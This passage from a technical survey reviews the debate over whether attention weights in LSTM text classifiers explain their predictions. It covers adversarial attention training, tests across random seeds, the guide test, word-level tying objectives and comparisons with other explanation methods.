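Success in the search thus often means that several hidden states are each sufficient for the output. Crediting only one of them would then be wrong, but the highlighted one may still have played a part, because removing either of two sufficient causes changes nothing even when both were at work. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and would want the model to highlight all of them.

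### Weights that no trained layer produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention offers an explanation of a prediction, which need not be the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity"). They also objected that the search picks new weights for each text independently, whereas an attention layer computes the weights for every text with the same Q and v. A layer that preferred "was" to "waste" in one review would probably give "was" more weight in others too, and its predictions there might suffer. Jain and Wallace concede that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

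The strength of this second objection depends on what the heat map is supposed to show. If the claim is that the classifier gave the review a low p because most of its attention was on "waste", moving the attention by hand is a fair test, even if no trained layer would move it there. Engineers likewise test what a component does by disconnecting it, even though the machine wasn't built to run that way. If the claim is instead that an equally good classifier could have had a completely different heat map, only a trained classifier can establish it, so Wiegreffe and Pinter set out to train one.

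### A classifier trained to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained an ordinary base model b. They then trained an adversary a, with the same architecture, to copy the base model's predictions while attending to different positions. The loss for each text is

loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the two models' predicted probabilities, and α_a and α_b are their attention weights. TVD is the total variation distance, which here is the change in p. KL is the relative entropy, which is large if the adversary gives high weight to words that have almost none in the base model. The constant λ sets how much KL counts relative to TVD. Suppose the base model gives a word a weight of 0.001 and the adversary moves almost all its attention to that word. KL is then about 6.9. With λ = 0.001, the KL term lowers the loss by 0.0069, so the move reduces the loss overall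 if it changes p by less than that.

For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the best F1 among those whose average JSD from the base model exceeded 0.4. The last column gives the TVD of a model trained only to copy the base model's predictions (λ = 0).

| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | JSD | TVD | TVD at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
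| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |

All four adversaries classify about as well as the base models. Choosing the best F1 on the test set slightly inflates their scores, but differences this small could easily be noise. Trained classifiers can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports Jain and Wallace's hypothesis.

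The datasets differ once the push gets stronger. At λ = 0.001, the adversary on Diabetes reached a JSD of 0.646, but its F1 fell to 0.690 from 0.779 at λ = 0. On IMDb, JSD reached 0.615 with almost no loss in F1, although the average change in p doubled from 0.011 to 0.022. On SST, JSD reached 0.623 with a TVD of 0.038, only 0.006 more than without the push, and F1 was practically unchanged at 0.815.

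Training also limits how much an adversary can manipulate attention in a single text. For the review with "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that searching text by text considerably exaggerates how easy it is to manipulate attention.

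Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the experiment and found it hard to interpret. An adversary that has to copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which may force it to use similar patterns in the texts and attend to similar words. This would make attention look harder to manipulate than it is. They also point out that a high JSD does not show whether attention moved to irrelevant words or to other words that are just as informative.

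### Easy to manipulate and still predictable

On SST, ordinary training gives similar attention weights from seed to seed by Wiegreffe and Pinter's measure, but a slight change to the loss makes them almost completely different. The adversary's JSD jumped from 0.150 at λ = 0.00052 to 0.514 at λ = 0.000525. At these values of λ, a KL of 5 offsets a change in p of only 0.0026 in the loss. These are single runs, so they don't reliably show the exact λ at which the jump occurs, but a very small λ was evidently enough to cause it.

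Attention weights can be both predictable and manipulable, because predictability depends on where ordinary training takes them, while manipulability depends on how far a different objective could move them without changing the predictions. In the invented review "a rather brilliant film", moving attention to "brilliant" slightly lowers the ordinary loss without changing the label. This advantage is present for every seed, so it can make the weights predictable, but an adversarial objective that rewards attention to other words can override it.

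Attention weights are always manipulable if they differ widely between ordinary runs that give nearly the same predictions, because those runs show that alternative weights exist. Manipulable weights can still be predictable, as on SST, so finding alternative weights adversarially is no evidence that the original weights were arbitrary.

Manipulability matters most when the person who trains the classifier wants to conceal something about it. Tutek and Šnajder cite experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep attention off chosen words without losing accuracy. A model trained this way could exploit a bias in its data without the bias showing in a heat map of its attention. Someone who receives a model from a stranger can't rule this out by knowing what ordinary training would have produced.

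### Weights as guides for a simpler classifier

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether attention weights would help a classifier that sees each word in isolation. They imposed a fixed set of attention weights on every text, in training and testing, in their simpler network without an LSTM. If informative words get high weights, this network should do well. The adversaries in the table are those with λ = 0.001, and the scores are F1 on the positive label.

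| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights scored higher than uniform weights on all four datasets. The margin was wide on Diabetes but only 0.012 on SST, about as much as scores vary between two seeds. The adversary's weights lowered the score on SST so much that the network did worse than a classifier that labels every sentence positive, which would score 0.67.

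On Diabetes, the adversary's weights were much worse than the ordinary ones but better than uniform weights, so they carried some information about the relevant words. On Anemia, they were as good as the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this exception to the few telling words in positive summaries, since those words are hard to replace, and to the adversary's smaller distance from the base model (a JSD of about 0.58, against more than 0.61 elsewhere). The difference in JSD seems too small to explain much, since 0.58 is 83% of the maximum. The adversary may have moved its attention from one telling word to another in these very long documents, which would produce a high JSD and equally useful weights, a possibility Tutek and Šnajder raised.

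The guide test is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on informative words, but weaker evidence that the weights explain the LSTM's decisions. The adversary on SST had an F1 of 0.815 with its own weights, while the simpler network scored 0.592 with the same weights. The adversary's encoder must therefore have carried evidence to positions whose own words are weak evidence of the label. Its weights could accurately show which hidden states it used and fail the test only because the words at those positions are uninformative. So failing the test doesn't establish that weights are unfaithful to their model. Passing doesn't establish that they are faithful either, because weights computed from word counts alone might also be a good guide.

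### The four combinations

Attention weights can have a large or small effect on a decision, and in either case they can be predictable or unpredictable. These four combinations have different consequences for using a heat map of the weights as an explanation.

| | Predictable weights | Unpredictable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Large contribution | Positive Diabetes summaries, probably | Texts with two interchangeable keywords |
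| Small contribution | AG News | Negative Diabetes summaries |

The case for reading attention as an explanation is strongest when the output depends heavily on the weights and the weights are predictable. Both are true of positive Diabetes summaries, where another training run would probably highlight much the same informative words. But each weight applies to a hidden state, so the reader still has to assume that the hidden state mostly represents the word at its position.

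Attention can contribute a lot to a decision even when its weights are unpredictable. If a review has two equally informative words, attention to either raises p, but the random seed can determine which gets more. The heat map from each run may describe its own model correctly, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that either map is unfaithful. But one model's heat map doesn't show that the more attended word matters more in reviews of this kind, because a different seed could have favored the other word.

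On AG News, learned attention added almost nothing to F1, yet the most attended position was the same in two runs about half the time. Such weights can reflect the data, or what the model has learned about words, without explaining its decision. When Snell and colleagues applied their probe to a copy with uniform attention, it found the most attended position in 39% of AG News texts and the most influential word, as measured by gradients, in 43%. Their theory that attention follows what the network has learned about words accounts for both results, even though training never directly rewards attention for matching a word's influence.

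A heat map of this kind can even highlight the right word. In "a rather brilliant film", learned weights would highlight "brilliant", which supplies the whole sum even under uniform attention. The word decides the label because its token logit is large, and the attention weight is only an unreliable sign of that. In the Yelp classifier of Snell and colleagues, attention was repeatable across seeds but mostly did not follow the evidence from single words, so predictable weights need not even show how words are associated with labels.

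In negative Diabetes summaries, no word identifies the label, attention contributes little to the decision, and its weights are unpredictable. A heat map of such a summary explains neither the decision nor the data, although it looks just like a heat map of a positive summary.

A reader cannot tell from a heat map which combination applies, and has to test contribution and predictability separately.

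### "If you don't need it"

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". But a trained classifier may depend on learned attention even when the task doesn't need it, as the IMDb results showed.

In another example, 20 Newsgroups, retraining with uniform weights lowered F1 by only 0.8 points. But when Tutek and Šnajder imposed uniform weights on classifiers that had learned attention, F1 fell by an average of 9.8 points over five runs. With dot-product attention, which computes the logits more simply, it fell by 35.2 points. F1 can exaggerate such a loss because it drops sharply if the altered model rarely predicts the positive label. Still, these classifiers clearly depended on their attention weights, even though the task did not require them, and the weights could be part of a faithful explanation of what the classifiers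 did.

This also makes 20 Newsgroups a less clear example of predictable weights that contribute little than it appears from the uniform baseline. AG News is a clearer example, since imposing uniform weights lowered the scores of Tutek and Šnajder's models by 2.3 points and the score of Vashishth and colleagues' model by 0.7.

If changing a trained classifier's attention weights hardly affects its output, the weights don't explain why it gave that output. They may still provide information about the words, but a table of word counts would often give the same information more directly.

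In their presentation of the work, Wiegreffe and Pinter set three conditions for faithful explanation. Attention weights should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and able to work out of context, as in the guide test. The conditions don't include stability across seeds. On SST, attention is barely necessary, very easy to manipulate, and slightly useful out of context.

### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

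Tutek and Šnajder attributed the problem to the training objective. Training a classifier to predict labels doesn't require its hidden states to preserve the identity of each word once it has extracted the information it needs, so they come to reflect the words at their positions less closely. To counteract this, they added a word-level objective. One version, called tying, penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and its word's embedding. Another hides some words and trains the encoder to predict them, as in BERT's training.

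For correctly labelled texts, they also averaged what is in effect the lexical probe β over all positions. An average close to 1 means that nearly every position is enough to produce the label, while one close to 0.5 means that most positions are neutral. The table compares ordinary classifiers with tied ones. Losses are the F1 points each model lost when uniform weights replaced its learned ones.

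| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss, ordinary | Loss, tied | Average probe, ordinary | Average probe, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 0.887 | 0.615 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 9.8 | 39.7 | 0.811 | 0.577 |
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 0.712 | 0.586 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 56.2 | 0.625 | 0.533 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 0.568 | 0.531 |

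The average probe of the ordinary models helps to explain why attention contributes so little on some tasks. It is highest on AG News and falls steadily to Anemia. The improvement of learned attention over Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline follows exactly the reverse order, with the least on AG News and the most on Anemia. On AG News, almost any position would do, so it hardly matters which one gets the attention.

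Tying made the weights matter more on every dataset and lowered F1 by about one point or less on most of them. In that respect it resembles Mohankumar and colleagues' training for varied hidden states. But adding layers to the LSTM made the weights matter less. On IMDb, uniform weights lowered an ordinary classifier's score by 10.0 points with one layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three, presumably because each layer further mixes information from different words.

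Tutek and Šnajder regard this fragility as an argument for interpretability, since it leaves fewer alternative heat maps that would give the same prediction. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the remaining heat map is faithful. They define relevant words as those a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and their datasets mostly lack human markings of those words. In one of their examples, all their models labelled an SST sentence negative, apparently only because it contained the word "difficult". A faithful heat map would highlight "difficult", but a human reader would call that highlighting a mistake. They acknowledge that the method is not foolproof.

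### Informative hidden states and influential words

Attention may be a better guide to hidden states than to words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) tested this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They ranked the positions in each test text by attention, pooled the hidden states of equal rank across all texts, and estimated the mutual information between each rank's hidden states and the model's output.

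Wen and colleagues found that in LSTMs with additive attention, as in the standard classifier, hidden states with higher attention weights were generally more informative. The correlation between the rankings by attention weight and by informativeness, weighted towards the top ranks, averaged 0.92 over their datasets. With dot-product attention, the average over three kinds of encoder was only 0.45. When they kept the hidden states fixed and retrained the attention layer from scratch, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly.

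The correlation also persisted under adversarial training, falling by at most 0.09 when Wiegreffe and Pinter's procedure was repeated on seven classification datasets. On AG News, the adversary's weights had a JSD of 0.664 from the original ones, yet were still higher on informative hidden states. This fits the guide test. If an adversary's encoder moves the evidence to new positions and its attention moves there too, its weights can correctly identify the informative hidden states without showing which words the evidence came from.

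These correlations are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show that the heat map for any one text is reliable. A hidden state can also be informative about the output without the output depending on it, for example when every other position carries the same evidence. Wen and colleagues note that their analysis covers only the hidden states, not the input words that a heat map displays. They also warn against interpreting the order of weights that are close together. In models with more uniform attention, the order of the weights matched the information in the hidden states less well.

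Some researchers had hoped to make attention easier to interpret by replacing softmax with functions that set most weights to exactly zero. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured how widely the influence on each hidden state is spread over the input words, from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For ordinary LSTMs, the average was 0.93 on SST, which corresponds to equal influence from about 15 words in a 19-word sentence, and 0.71 on IMDb, which corresponds to about 40 words in a 179-word review. With sparse attention, the averages were 0.91 and 0.72, so attending to fewer hidden states did not mean relying on fewer words.

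On IMDb, the agreement between attention and the importance of input words fell as the weights became sparser. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparsity encourages the encoder to spread information over other hidden states. They also report that importance spreads over more words as sparsity increases, but this finding is unclear because the negative correlations they give imply the opposite under their own definition of sparsity.

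Wen and colleagues found that making the weights more uneven usually improved their correlation or left it unchanged. This may be compatible with the result above, because one study compared attention with hidden states and the other with words. Sharper attention could identify the useful hidden states better even as those states become harder to trace back to words.

### Disagreement among explanation methods

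Poor agreement with other measures of importance counts against attention only if those measures are reliable. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compares attention with LIME and four methods based on gradients or on differences in the network's activations. It finds that these methods often disagree with one another too, and argues that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with them.

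Their results support this better for transformers than for recurrent classifiers. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average τ between pairs of the other methods on film reviews was between 0.04 and 0.55. In an LSTM with the same kind of attention as Jain and Wallace's, it was between 0.44 and 0.97, while attention's τ with each of these methods was between 0.11 and 0.25. So in the models that started the dispute, attention agrees less with the other methods than they do with each other. Some of those methods are similar, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, but LIME works quite differently and its τ with each of the others was still at least 0.44.

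Neely and colleagues make a stronger point about rank correlation itself, which can be near zero even when heat maps agree on the word a reader would notice. For the sentence "technically , the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", yet their average τ was 0.01. Heat maps from different training runs also often agree on the most noticeable word but rank the rest almost independently. Neely and colleagues recommend instead asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition about the task. This tests plausibility, and attention that follows word counts could pass the test even when the weights have little effect on the model's decisions.

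In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) mathematically compared attention weights, gradients and LIME for a transformer with a single attention layer. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful explanations than the weights alone. This is partly because each position in the standard classifier adds α × γ to the sum, where α is the attention weight and γ is the token logit. The weight is always positive, so it can't show which label a word favours, and it leaves out the size of the logit. In their sentiment example, all the methods gave "questionable" high importance, but attention ranked "popular" above it and could not mark "questionable" as negative. They also judge that neither side of the 2019 dispute had a solid theoretical foundation.

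### Stable weights that do nothing

Unstable attention weights are a problem for anyone who wants one heat map per text. Training methods can reduce the instability, but stable weights can still have no effect on decisions. When Tutek and Šnajder first trained classifiers with dot-product attention, they used their software's default starting values, and the weights always converged to uniform values. The weights from such runs would agree almost perfectly, but altering them after training did not change F1.

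Some methods for stabilising attention may reduce its influence on predictions. SEAT, for example, is designed to find attention weights that can be changed slightly without changing the prediction much. Tutek and Šnajder instead want a classifier whose prediction changes when its attention weights are altered. This second kind would be more useful to someone who needs to know why a hospital classifier assigned a diabetes code, even if it highlighted different words after retraining.
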